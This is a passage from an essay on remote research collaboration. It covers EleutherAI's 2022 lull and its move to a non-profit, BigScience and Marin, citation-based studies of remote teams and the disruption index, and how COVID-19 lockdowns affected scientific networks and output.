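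Two strangers could therefore test the same model honestly and get very different results. To fix this, EleutherAI built the Evaluation Harness, a shared program that gives every model the same questions in the same way. It has since become a standard tool for testing open models. The harness makes results comparable, which helps people rely on a stranger's numbers, but someone with experience still has to judge whether a test measures what people think it does.

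### The lull of 2022

After GPT-NeoX-20B came out, EleutherAI went quiet. In its second retrospective, the group calls April to July 2022 its "identity crisis", and its members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over.

Many of the people who had led EleutherAI's work were leaving. Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, an alignment company. Gao and Ben Wang went to OpenAI. Stability AI, which would release the image generator Stable Diffusion that August, hired most of the members who could build text-to-image models. Louis Castricato started CarperAI, a lab for training models with human feedback, which had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers within eight months. Stella Biderman, who would later run EleutherAI, and Jon Tow were busy with BigScience, another open project.

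Even the people who stayed active worked mostly on projects organised elsewhere. Researchers wanted to be where the activity was, so they took their work to other groups. That left less happening at EleutherAI, which gave others a reason to leave.

A single departure can quickly empty a server this way. Suppose there are ten regulars, and each stays only while enough others are active. The most committed would stay alone, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to the least committed, who needs nine. While all ten are there, everyone stays. If the least committed person leaves, each of the others still sees eight people, which is enough for all of them. But if the most committed person leaves, the least committed sees only eight others and leaves too. Then the person who needed eight sees seven and leaves, and this continues until nobody is left. Real communities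 are less fragile, because friends stay for each other and newcomers arrive, but EleutherAI lost several of its most committed people within a few months.

Leahy and Biderman each gave a reason for the departures. Leahy had concluded that people won't do boring work unless someone pays them. The group's history supports this. The GPT-Neo models sat in storage, nobody moved checkpoints until the run crashed, and the group took about a year to write a paper on VQGAN-CLIP, its popular image generator. The tuned lens, a promising tool for seeing what a model predicts at each stage of its processing, made little progress until a new volunteer took it over.

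Biderman also thought EleutherAI was too chaotic, but she put more weight on the job market. The group taught volunteers skills that companies would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for, then asked them to keep using those skills for free. On this view, training people so well hurt the group. It had taken over two of a hub's functions, apprenticeship and matching people to jobs, but the jobs were at other organizations.

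A physical hub loses less than an online community when someone changes jobs. An engineer who leaves one Bay Area company for another may still meet her old colleagues at parties and tell them which ideas look promising. A volunteer who joins a company with secret research can stay on Discord, but she usually can't discuss that work in public. Gao, however, kept contributing to alignment discussions at EleutherAI after moving to OpenAI.

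Linux has largely avoided this problem because the companies that hire its developers also need Linux and pay them to keep working on it, whereas OpenAI didn't need EleutherAI's next model. The Busy Beaver community has kept its volunteers despite having little money, perhaps because few employers need people who can determine whether six-state Turing machines halt.

The group's goal of giving researchers a large model they could examine was also becoming less urgent. By that December, anyone could download five models larger than GPT-NeoX-20B, the biggest of which was the size of GPT-3. Some volunteers may have felt that they had finished.

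Nothing in this story shows that distance caused the lull. A laboratory in one building would probably have lost the same people to the same offers if it had also paid nobody. Still, Leahy and Black set up their company, Conjecture, in a cramped rented office rather than on another Discord server. It soon had 18 full-time staff, and MATS's first British cohort was across the street.

### Paying people to stay

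Biderman also had job offers from companies, but she wanted to keep working on open models. She spent the summer of 2022 planning how to turn EleutherAI into a non-profit institute. She first had to get people working on the server again, because many visitors had come to watch researchers at work, even if they never joined a project.

Biderman opened a public channel for her own project, Pythia, a set of models with many saved checkpoints for studying how models change during training. She persuaded Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson to run projects in public channels too. She also helped current and former core members find funding to work on EleutherAI part-time, and Stability AI gave the group what it called critical support. In the example of the ten regulars, one person willing to work alone is enough to bring everyone back, because each return meets the next person's condition for returning.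 Biderman was close to being that person, but she also had money to offer, and the effects of the channels and the pay can't be separated using the available record.

By the end of the year, nearly a dozen people were writing papers on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and the original channel had become so crowded that EleutherAI added several more. The group released the Pythia models in December, and two papers cited them within a week.

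EleutherAI announced its incorporation as a non-profit in March 2023, saying it was "unsustainable" for most contributors to do advanced research on top of a 40-hour working week. Leahy and Black formally stepped down as leaders, though Leahy joined the board, and Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit took over. In a TechCrunch article preserved by LBC Group as *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*, Biderman said that full-time staff could take on longer and more complicated projects than volunteers.

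Paying salaries solved Leahy's problem better than it solved Biderman's. In February 2025 The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired away EleutherAI employees by offering three or four times their pay. The institute's annual budget was less than $3 million, below the reported cost of training GPT-3 once. A well-known investor offered to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its non-profit status, but Biderman refused.

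### A volunteer community or a remote institute?

As of late 2026, EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. They still coordinate their projects mainly on the public Discord server, where a visitor can't easily tell who is paid. Some of their research aims to make open-weight models safer.

EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* gives larger numbers, with more than 200 active members a month and more than 150 "community researchers", from over 30 countries. If both sets of figures are right, only around one in ten of those researchers is a regular volunteer by the stricter count.

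It isn't clear whether the paid staff has grown or shrunk. The 2023 announcement said that more than twenty regular contributors were working full-time on research. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* took this to mean that EleutherAI employed them, but the announcement didn't specify who paid them, and some may have worked for friendly companies.

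Volunteers still get a lot done in short projects. The idea for the Summer of Open AI Research, an online programme for people with little experience, came from a conversation in the server's off-topic channel. In its first year, 2025, the organisers had no budget. They expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. According to EleutherAI's retrospective, 142 people joined 12 projects and 99 of them (70%) were still active at the end, although two projects stopped after the first week. At least four papers reached conference workshops, and most of the participants involved had never published before. Volunteering for a few weeks in summer is much easier than working evenings for two years, and members had by then learned to offer newcomers a project and a mentor instead of leaving them to find their own.

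EleutherAI succeeded as a volunteer community for about 20 months, from its founding to the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, but couldn't continue on that basis. It is now better described as a small remote institute that lets the public watch and join in. The volunteer period showed that people who had mostly never met could train a large model if someone lent them the machines. The institute is a more useful example for anyone wondering how to employ alignment researchers outside the Bay Area, because it suggests that a small staff can do experiments for years without sharing a building. Its record doesn't show how much more the same fifteen people would have done if they had shared one.

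### BigScience, LAION and Marin

Most developers of open language models build their models privately and then publish them. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed developers from 14 projects and found that a small, selected group usually does the early work and more people join after the release. They name EleutherAI, BigScience and Marin as projects that involved a community from the start.

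BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, and the French public bodies behind Jean Zay, a supercomputer with nearly 2,700 GPUs. They agreed to train a very large model, then recruited researchers to design it. The result was BLOOM, released in 2022, which has 176 billion parameters and handles 46 human languages. BigScience had used a government supercomputer to reach EleutherAI's goal of a model the size of GPT-3.

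*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people registered for the project. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) traces at least one contribution to each of 308 participants, in 38 countries. Participants worked in 30 groups, each with its own chairs. Their main discussions took place in Hugging Face's invitation-only workspace on Slack, a workplace chat service, but outsiders could read the working documents.

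BigScience relied more on live conversation than EleutherAI did. Its organisers put written discussion first so that people in any time zone could take part, but they found that meetings conveyed nuance better. They held six project-wide events and regular calls between the chairs, and struggled to find times that suited every continent. Live discussion mattered most when members were drafting a charter of shared values and disagreed about what words such as "inclusivity" meant. For the final version they resorted to a questionnaire, which reached busy people but left less room for discussion.

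The supercomputer was also available only for a fixed period. Ideally, one group would have settled the rules for using data before another looked for sources and a third cleaned the text, but with limited time they had to do much of this at once, with mixed results. EleutherAI, by contrast, had been able to extend its model's training by 100 billion tokens because the results looked good.

LAION, which builds large open collections of images and captions, fell between the two. Phang and colleagues report that it had a public Discord server but used private threads heavily and did much of its research on a second, private server before showing it to the public. LAION and BigScience both produced widely used work, so a distributed project evidently doesn't have to hold every conversation in public. Privacy may help people speak freely or avoid being scooped, but it also keeps newcomers from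 learning by reading the discussions.

Marin, the most recent of these projects, is even more open than EleutherAI was. It publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it goes, and anyone can contribute through GitHub and Discord. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford University in 2024. Its early models ran on free TPUs from the same Google programme that had helped EleutherAI.

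In the summer of 2025, Marin was training a 32-billion-parameter model when the students went away, leaving one full-time engineer. The run began to suffer from loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's error. Because the charts were public, many outsiders offered opinions. According to Marin's retrospective, some thought the run was doomed, some hedged, and others found the spikes acceptable. The engineer still had to choose between these diagnoses and do the work. After trying several remedies, the engineer fixed the problem by changing the model's design partway through training.

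Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) presented the model as proof that a tiny team with good tools can train a serious model. It was the best fully open model of its kind when it came out. But Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that the project reached its limit that same summer, because one full-time person was too few to look after a large run on borrowed machines. Hall couldn't take a holiday without checking in.

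Soon afterwards Marin joined Open Athena, a non-profit that helps academics use advanced AI, and within about a year it had grown from one full-time employee to ten. Its next big model has 535 billion parameters. The computing power came from a foundation set up by Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, and his wife Lori. Hall missed the preparations because of a family holiday and then illness, and the team launched the run without him. The main phase of training finished on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). An open project can also stay fairly close to the leaders. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts one of Marin's smaller models nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

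EleutherAI, BigScience and Marin all relied on computers that a company, a government or a rich donor let them use for free. EleutherAI and Marin both did impressive work with almost no paid staff, found that they couldn't continue that way, and became small organisations with salaried staff. Open Athena now employs every engineer who works full-time on Marin (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). It has an office in Boston and announced another in London in September (Open Athena, 2026), although people anywhere can still follow Marin's experiments as they run.

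## Papers and patents by teams spread across cities

Databases of papers and patents cover millions of obscure teams as well as famous ones, and they record where each member was based. Researchers can use them to check whether teams spread across cities produce less original work than teams in one place. The best-known study is *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, by Lin, Frey and Wu (*Nature*, 2023). It measures originality with the disruption score, which is calculated from citations.

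### How the score works

Take any paper and look at the later papers that cite it or its references. Some cite the paper but none of its references, and their number is i. Others cite both the paper and at least one of its references (j). The rest cite at least one of the references but not the paper itself (k). The disruption score is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Suppose a paper has ten references. Over the next five years, 40 papers cite it but none of its references, 10 cite it along with one or more of its references, and 50 cite only its references. Its score is (40 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.3. If the 40 and the 10 were swapped, the score would be −0.3. The reasoning is that later authors stop citing earlier work if a new paper replaces it, but cite both if the new paper builds on it.

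Scores run from −1 to 1, but most are close to zero because well-known references make k very large. If 950 papers had cited only the references, the first score would have been 0.03. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, in the top 1%, and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, in the bottom 6%. The genome paper has still been enormously useful, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

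### Twenty million papers and four million patents

Lin and colleagues analysed 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. They counted a team as on-site if all its members were in the same city and as remote otherwise. They called a paper or patent disruptive if more later works cited it without citing its references than cited both.

Papers by on-site teams were disruptive 28% of the time, compared with 22% for teams whose members were on average more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the shares were 67% and 55%. But work by more distant teams received more citations.

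Most of the gap has little to do with distance. Remote teams tend to be larger, and larger teams' papers score lower. Remote teams have also become more common over time, while scores have fallen for everyone. And scientists who often work remotely may produce less disruptive papers wherever they are. Lin and colleagues controlled for team size, period, field, and the authors' experience, mix of disciplines and how closely they were connected. They also used author fixed effects, which compare each scientist's remote papers with the same scientist's on-site papers. With these controls, the predicted share of disruptive papers was 20.4% for on-site teams and 19.5% for remote teams, and the share of disruptive patents was 58.2% and 56.5%.

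Another of their analyses compares all remote teams with all on-site ones. For papers, the gap is 4.8 percentage points before controls. It falls to 3.8 after controlling for team size, to 2.6 after also controlling for whether the paper appeared after 2000, and to 1.5 after adding author fixed effects. The remaining controls, which they could calculate for only some papers, reduce it to 0.9.

The patent figures can also overcount remote teams, because the database gives inventors' places of residence. Colleagues who share a laboratory but live in neighbouring towns therefore count as remote. This may be common, since three-quarters of patent teams counted as remote and 70% of those had an average distance of under 200 kilometres. The comparison with teams more than 600 kilometres apart largely avoids the problem.

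The raw share of disruptive papers was 28% for local teams, 24% for remote teams within one time zone and 22% for teams across time zones, so much of the fall appears as soon as a team spans two cities. Goldbeck found a similar pattern among open-source developers.

Even the small gap that remains may not be an effect of distance. According to Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023), the science journalist John Timmer suggested that scientists with new ideas may be more likely to stick to experimental approaches they know. Author fixed effects can't rule out this kind of explanation. If a biologist kept her riskiest idea for the colleague next door and did more routine work with a partner abroad, her remote papers would score lower even if distance did no harm.

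### Who has the ideas

Lin and colleagues also collected 89,575 published statements of what each author contributed to a paper. The statements came from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*, about two-thirds of them from *PLOS ONE*, and included papers by 21,373 scientists who had worked both on-site and remotely. These scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of their on-site papers and 51% of their remote ones. They also took part less often in writing (60% on-site and 49% remote) and data analysis (58% and 50%) when they worked remotely, but performed experiments about as often (42% and 43%).

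The same person does fewer kinds of work in a remote team, and the biggest drop is in conceiving the research. This is partly because remote teams are larger. About 90% of members help conceive the research in a team of two, but only about 40% do in a team of ten. After allowing for team size, field and period, the drop in conceiving was 5.4 percentage points instead of 12, while the share performing experiments rose by 1.6 points.

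Lin and colleagues found the same pattern among pairs of scientists who had worked together both on-site and remotely. The pairs jointly conceived 33.5% of their on-site papers and 28.3% of their remote ones. With the same controls, the difference was about 2 percentage points.

On-site and remote teams differed most when one author was much better known than the other. In on-site teams, two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, however different their citation counts. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for authors with equal citations but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many as the other. Lin and colleagues conclude that remote teams give newcomers technical tasks and leave the ideas to established scientists. They also note that on-site pairs with very different citation counts may often be students and supervisors, who are likely to plan research together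 anyway. But this is also a reason to take the result seriously, because newcomers pick up tacit knowledge partly by planning projects with their supervisors.

Some of this division of labour is sensible. The sociologist Erin Leahey told Axios that people can split data analysis into smaller tasks, and the online projects in mathematics and software relied on splitting work in the same way. A new idea is harder to divide among people in different cities. Polymath1's members did develop ideas together online, but its core was a handful of acquaintances.

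### What happens when a team splits up

In *Disrupting Science* (2022), a working paper released a year before the *Nature* paper, the economists Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente reached a different conclusion about recent years. Frey also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. The working paper is the full version of the research in the VoxEU column that called local and digital networks complements.

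Chen and colleagues defined a team as an exact set of authors and followed 12.9 million teams from 1961 to 2020. They counted a team as distributed if at least one member belonged to a different institution. They called a team's work in a given year disruptive if its average score was in the top 10%. About 13% of teams published in more than one year, and some of these went from co-located to distributed, for instance because a member took a job elsewhere. Comparing the same team's papers before and after the change avoids the problem that scientists may choose different partners for different kinds of work.

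The column reported that a split lowers a team's chance of disruptive research by about 2 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. In the working paper, distributed teams were 2 points less likely than co-located ones to do disruptive work, but this compares different teams. When the same team split up, its chance fell by only 0.6 points on average, though the fall grew to more than 2 points by the fourth year. A slow decline would make sense if teams first publish ideas they had while together, but teams also tend to become less disruptive as they age. Chen and colleagues allowed for how long a team had been publishing and found a similar average effect.

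The effect was negative until 2010, close to zero for the 2010s as a whole, and positive after 2015, when teams spread across cities became more likely to produce disruptive work. The University of Oxford publicised the research under the headline *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*.

Chen and colleagues credit better tools, such as Zoom for video calls, Slack for chat and Overleaf for editing papers together online. As evidence, they show that splitting up did less harm when the members' countries had more broadband connections. That result is only weakly significant, and broadband could at best have cancelled the penalty, so it can't account for a reversal. They estimate a penalty of 1 point with no broadband, shrinking by 0.16 points for every ten subscriptions per hundred people. It would reach zero at about 62 subscriptions per hundred, just above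 the highest figure in their data. The data also don't show which teams used Zoom or Slack.

### Why the two papers disagree

The *Nature* paper acknowledges comments from Presidente but doesn't discuss the reversal. It couldn't have detected one, because it divides time only into before and after 2000. The penalty for papers shrank from 1.3 points before 2000 to 0.8 afterward, and an average over twenty years could easily hide a reversal in the last five. The penalty for patents seemed to grow from 0.6 points to 0.9, but that change is less than twice its standard error and may be due to chance. Both studies therefore show a shrinking penalty for papers, but they differ on whether it has disappeared.

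The two studies also define "distributed" and "disruptive" differently. Lin and colleagues count a team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, which are in the same city, as on-site, while Chen and colleagues count it as distributed. In one study, a paper is disruptive if its score is even slightly above zero, while in the other it must score in the top tenth. Both results could be right if remote teams write fewer mildly disruptive papers but just as many highly disruptive ones.

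For online communities, the most important difference between these studies is who the collaborators were. Lin and colleagues compared a scientist's on-site papers with remote papers that often had other coauthors. Chen and colleagues kept the coauthors the same, and most of the teams that changed had started out in one institution. Their members had already worked in the same place for months or years and learned how the others think. If video calls now let such a group keep working together after someone moves away, that is only weak evidence about how well strangers who start out online can collaborate.

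The reversal also depends on papers that had little time to gather citations. One more citation can change a 2019 paper with three citations from disruptive to not disruptive. Chen and colleagues compared papers only with others from the same field and year, which corrects for the low counts in general but doesn't help if the first people to cite a distributed team's work differ from those who cite it later. It seems fairly safe to say that the penalty has shrunk, but the claim that it has become an advantage needs to be tested again with another ten years of citations.

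The studies also disagree about citations. Lin and colleagues found more citations at greater distances, while in the other study a team's citations fell by 6% after it split. Comparing different teams, unlike following one team, brings in large, well-funded international projects that many people cite. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025) looked at preprints after 2020 and found greater distances and fewer citations. Physics World reported that this surprised Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

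### Criticism of the score

Both studies depend on the disruption score, and critics doubt that it measures disruption. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the score falls as reference lists get longer, regardless of any change in the quality of ideas. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Longer lists raise k, the number of papers that cite an article's references but not the article itself, and this pushes every score towards zero.

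Lin and colleagues used only the sign of the score, which k can't change. But longer reference lists can still change the sign. In the worked example, 40 papers cited the focal paper alone and 10 cited it with one of its ten references. Suppose the focal paper had listed 50 references, and 20 of those 40 papers had also cited one of the extra ones. Then i would be 20 and j would be 30, and the paper would no longer count as disruptive, although it contained the same idea and had the same readers.

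Petersen and colleagues criticise the *Nature* paper by name for not controlling for the number of references and citations. They note that the DNA paper had 6 references and two authors, while the genome paper had 452 references and more than 200 authors. They also suspect self-citation, because j rises when a team's members cite their new paper along with their older ones, and larger teams have more members who can do this. They didn't test whether the distance penalty would remain after these corrections, and it might not, since less than one point of it is left.

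Missing data could also make old papers look more disruptive. If a database has lost a paper's references, no later paper can appear to cite them, so j and k are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. This happens more often with older papers, which on-site teams were more likely to write. Researchers still dispute whether it explains the general decline in scores. Those who reported the decline in 2023 replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that it persists in their critics' own data. Their later inventory, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. But many of these studies draw on the same few databases, and because they examine change over time, they can't settle whether distance matters.

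Lin and Wu, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, have since narrowed their claims about the score. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) conclude that it measures whether a paper has replaced its most cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles. On that reading, a paper that opens a new question may score poorly because it has nothing to replace. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports that across 41 million papers, more novel papers tended to be less disruptive. "Breakthrough" is therefore too strong a word for what either study counted.

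Some evidence doesn't depend on the score. Lin and colleagues found that 0.40% of on-site papers introduced a new scientific concept, compared with 0.32% of remote ones. Among patents, 3.33% of on-site ones and 3.22% of remote ones introduced a new technology code. These figures aren't adjusted for team size or period, which could explain the differences. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) measured whether a paper opens up questions for others to answer, and found that such papers tend to come from small, early-career teams working close together.

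In *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*, Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025) offer a partial explanation for the on-site advantage. They measured how often the references in each of 53.8 million papers cited one another. On-site teams' references cited one another less, and papers with such references scored as more disruptive. Controlling for this noticeably weakened the link between distance and disruption. Perhaps people in one place are better at connecting separate subjects. Or the score may automatically favour such papers, because someone who cites a paper from a tightly connected literature is likely to cite one of its references too. If connecting separate subjects is what helps, a remote team could do it deliberately.

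### Communities without a fixed team

Both studies begin with published papers and their lists of authors, so the data leave out forum posts, shared code and public chats. Neither covers a community like EleutherAI's Discord server or the people who commented on Gowers's blog. Lin and colleagues kept only journal articles, which excluded 4.8 million conference papers, although machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences.

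They also required at least two authors, each with exactly one affiliation. Polymath1's paper appeared under a single collective name, so it would look like the work of one person. A paper by mxdys, the pseudonymous Busy Beaver contributor, would be excluded for lack of an affiliation. Chen and colleagues treat a group as a new team whenever one author joins or leaves, which would count an open project as dozens of unrelated teams. Both studies miss in-person and online projects that never led to a paper.

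These studies also count a team as remote whenever its authors list addresses in different cities. Two coauthors in Paris and Frankfurt may spend a week together every month, while two in the same city may communicate only by email. Many remote teams would never have existed without the internet, because the person with the right skills lived elsewhere. Their alternative was a worse collaborator or no project, but the studies compare their papers with those of teams that had a good partner nearby.

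Being on-site is also different from being in a hub, since three colleagues in a small university town count as on-site just as three in San Francisco do. Lin and colleagues found that on-site teams' papers beat the overall average for disruption in 76% of cities. Those cities had only 58% of on-site teams, so the cities that did worse were typically the larger research centres. For patents, on-site teams beat the average in only 48% of cities, but those cities had 76% of the teams, so the larger centres typically did better. These figures don't adjust for field or period, but they provide no evidence that scientists who already share a city would write more disruptive papers by moving together to a bigger centre.

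## The COVID-19 lockdowns as a test of research without offices

Scientists who write papers with people in other cities have usually chosen to, so it is hard to separate the effects of distance from their reasons for accepting it. The COVID-19 lockdowns are a useful natural experiment because they removed that choice for almost everyone. In March 2020, universities in much of the world closed within weeks of one another, and researchers had to work from home whether or not they preferred an office.

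The lockdowns were a messy test of research without offices, because much more changed than where people worked. Laboratories closed, parents had to look after their children during working hours, and many people were ill or caring for someone who was. *Immediate and longer-term impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific productivity* (Meirmans, Postma and colleagues, 2025) summarises surveys from the first weeks, in which scientists who did experiments reported losing 30–40% of their research time. In *Continued impact of COVID-19 pandemic on clinical and translational science early-career researchers*, a follow-up survey from the second half of 2021, 75% of participants said the pandemic had affected their research in both 2020 and 2021.

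Many scientists also switched to studying the virus. Only 3.7% of English-language research from 2020 to 2022 was about COVID-19, according to *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*. But *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature* reports that 65 of the 100 most-cited papers published in 2020 were about COVID-19. Anyone comparing citations before and after 2020 has to exclude the COVID-19 papers first.

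A community that works online in an ordinary year has none of these problems, so working apart may by itself reduce output less than the lockdowns did.

### Email between researchers at MIT

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) halted in-person research on 23 March 2020. Carmody et al. (2022) used anonymised email counts from late December 2019 to mid-July 2021 to see how the halt changed contacts among 2,834 MIT researchers.

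For each day, Carmody and Mazzarello linked two people if each had emailed the other. They called the link a weak tie if the two had no other contact in common that day. Suppose a chemist and an economist exchange emails on Tuesday, and nobody else exchanges emails with both. Their link is a weak tie, and news from economics might reach the chemist's group only through it. If they exchange emails again on Wednesday and a statistician does so with both of them, their link is not weak that day. The measure is rough, since two old friends who share no correspondents that day would also have a weak tie. But the researchers got very similar results when they defined weak ties as links between people who seldom emailed.

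The researchers had about as many links within and between their departments as before the campus closed. But the daily number of weak ties fell by about 56, or 6.2%, as soon as it closed, and the number of new weak ties fell by 38.7%. The researchers' contacts also began to change less from week to week. Fackler and colleagues cite a similar finding for more than 60,000 Microsoft employees, whose contacts became more static and isolated.

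To estimate the long-term loss of weak ties, Carmody and Mazzarello predicted how many there would have been without a lockdown. They based the prediction on weekend emails, because most researchers had stayed away from the office at weekends even before the lockdown. The estimated loss is more than 4,800 weak ties over 18 months in the paper's summary, but 5,110 between 23 March 2020 and 15 July 2021, just under 16 months, in its detailed results.

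Both totals seem to add up each week's shortfall, so a tie that was missing for ten weeks would count ten times, not as one lost acquaintance. Spread over the whole period, 5,110 comes to a little over 70 fewer weak ties on a typical weekday, a loss of about 8% from a starting level of about 900.

The weekend comparison is also limited because the study had only three months of email from before the lockdown, and because people who work from home may stop distinguishing between weekdays and weekends. Fackler and colleagues cite evidence that GitHub users became more likely to work at weekends during the pandemic. If MIT's researchers did the same, their weekend emails would have predicted too many weekday ties and exaggerated the loss.

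Comparing people by the distance between their offices helps somewhat. Among people in different laboratories less than 150 metres apart, new weak ties fell by an estimated 588 in total. Carmody and Mazzarello found no significant change among people who worked farther apart. They argue that childcare and similar problems should have affected contact with distant colleagues just as much, so the loss among neighbours must come from no longer being in the same place. But the estimates for longer distances are too imprecise to rule out an equally large fall, which weakens the argument.

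New weak ties between members of the same laboratory rose by an estimated 1,765, probably because people began to email the small questions they used to ask in person. Email records can therefore show a new tie between two people who already talked in person.

MIT reopened its campus in September 2021, but many laboratories allowed people in on at most three days a week, and limits remained on how many could eat together. The daily number of weak ties was about 68 higher than in the same weeks a year earlier. Neighbours accounted for a larger share of new ties than expected, but the total number of new ties was no higher than predicted. Some of the recovery may have come from old acquaintances getting back in touch.

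Carmody and Mazzarello also built a simulation to see whether physical proximity could produce this pattern. On each simulated day, the chance that two people exchange emails depends on their past contact, whether they belong to the same department and whether they have a contact in common. These influences become stronger or weaker if their offices are within 150 metres of each other. In the settings they chose, this proximity quadruples the weight given to contacting someone new and cuts the weight given to repeating last week's contact by more than half.

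When the researchers simulated everyone being far apart from 23 March 2020, the number of weak ties dropped by 65 a day, close to the real drop of 56. In the simulation, the ties came back when everyone returned to their offices. However, the researchers had chosen some of the settings to match patterns in the real emails, so the simulation shows that the loss of proximity could explain the drop but doesn't rule out other causes.

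### Fewer new projects

*Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of faculty members and heads of research groups in the United States and Europe, which were conducted in April 2020 and January 2021 and received 6,982 responses. In April the scientists were working about 14% fewer hours than before the pandemic, but by January the difference was only 4%.

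Finished work fell less than new projects did. About two-thirds of the scientists did no research on COVID-19 in 2020. Their new publications fell by 9% compared with 2019, and their submissions by 15%. They started 36% fewer new projects, or about one fewer each than the usual three or so a year. Scientists who did work on COVID-19 reported almost no change in any of these numbers.

The fall in new projects was about the same in nearly every field. If closed laboratories had been the main cause, the fall should have been much smaller among researchers who need only a computer. Gao and colleagues therefore suspect causes common to all scientists, and their results are consistent with the idea that people need to meet to come up with projects. They also looked at 9.5 million articles and preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before peer review). On papers that weren't about COVID-19,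 the share of author pairs who had never published together before fell by about 5% in 2020. Among preprints, the fall was larger in the second half of the year.

But childcare, stress and moving courses online also affected every field. New projects fell most among women and parents of young children, which suggests that childcare explains a good part of the loss. People who felt strongly about the pandemic may have been more likely to answer the survey, and scientists don't all mean the same thing by a "new project". The 36% figure is probably better evidence that something went wrong early in the research process than of how much damage losing offices did.

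### Why the harm appears late

Scientists often publish a paper years after they have the idea for it. Suppose an ecologist starts one project a year and publishes the results three years later. If she starts nothing in 2020, she still publishes her projects from 2017, 2018 and 2019 on time, or even early, because being stuck at home gives her more time to write. The gap in her publications comes in 2023, long after her office has reopened.

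An ecologist who answered a survey in 2020 predicted "a huge gap in 2022 publications". Meirmans and colleagues looked for such a gap in ecology and evolution, a field that published little about COVID-19. They used records of 233,289 manuscripts submitted to 25 journals between 2012 and mid-2023. Submissions had been growing by about 2% a year, jumped by 11% when the pandemic began, and then fell by about 11% a year until the data ended. Meirmans and colleagues describe the fall as 13% a year, but that figure is the change from the earlier growth rate.

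Ecologists depend on field trips and living organisms, so travel bans and closed laboratories probably hurt their work more than that of mathematicians. Meirmans and colleagues also point to university budgets, which shrank in some countries during the pandemic.

Scientific output also fell outside ecology. Rousseau, Garcia-Zorita and Sanz-Casado (2025), in *The long shadow of COVID-19*, tracked the output of fourteen countries. In most Western countries it peaked in 2021 and then fell for two years, even with the life sciences and biomedicine excluded, while in China and India it kept growing. Rousseau and colleagues suggest that output fell because researchers had written up their stockpile of old ideas during the lockdowns, but say they can't fully explain the pattern.

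By contrast, Rusti, Ahrabian and colleagues (2025), in *Surprising resilience of scientific publication during a global pandemic*, found that publications and co-authorships surged in 2020 and had returned to their earlier trends by late 2022. Therefore, a gap probably followed the lockdowns in some fields and countries, but nobody has shown how much of it came from people not meeting.

### More distant co-authors and fewer citations

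In the following years, researchers began to write more papers with people far away. Venturini and colleagues studied 1.6 million preprints by 1.2 million authors from 2000 to 2023. About half of the preprints were in physics, and most of the rest in computer science or mathematics. They calculated the average distance between the institutions of each paper's authors, then fitted curves to the monthly averages to find when the trend changed.

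Venturini and colleagues found that the share of co-author pairs from different institutions, which had been falling since 2015, began to rise in 2021. The average distance between co-authors also began to grow faster that year. The number of citations a preprint received in its first year had been rising since 2000 but fell after 2020. Both trends remained when they excluded papers about COVID-19. They conclude that remote work widened scientists' networks but may have reduced the quality of their research, because scientists had fewer spontaneous conversations.

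Their data can't establish the second part. The pandemic affected every author in the sample, so there is no comparison group to separate its effect from anything else that changed how scientists cite one another after 2020. Papers seemed to do best within a certain range of distances, although Physics World summarised the study as finding that citations fell steadily with distance. The rise in distance and the fall in citations happened at about the same time but may have had separate causes.

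The fall in citations surprised Lingfei Wu because it seemed to contradict his study of papers and patents. He told Physics World that remote teams had historically done "more impactful but less innovative work", and gave the Human Genome Project as an example, so he would have expected a shift to remote work to increase impact.

Both findings could be right. Wu's study compared nearby teams with distant ones, while Venturini and colleagues mainly compared earlier years with later ones. If papers of every kind attracted fewer citations after 2020, distant teams could still be ahead of local ones. Wu advises scientists to use remote tools to carry out their ideas and to save their time together for discussion and brainstorming. This advice fits his study's finding on who conceives the research in remote teams, but the preprint data don't test it.

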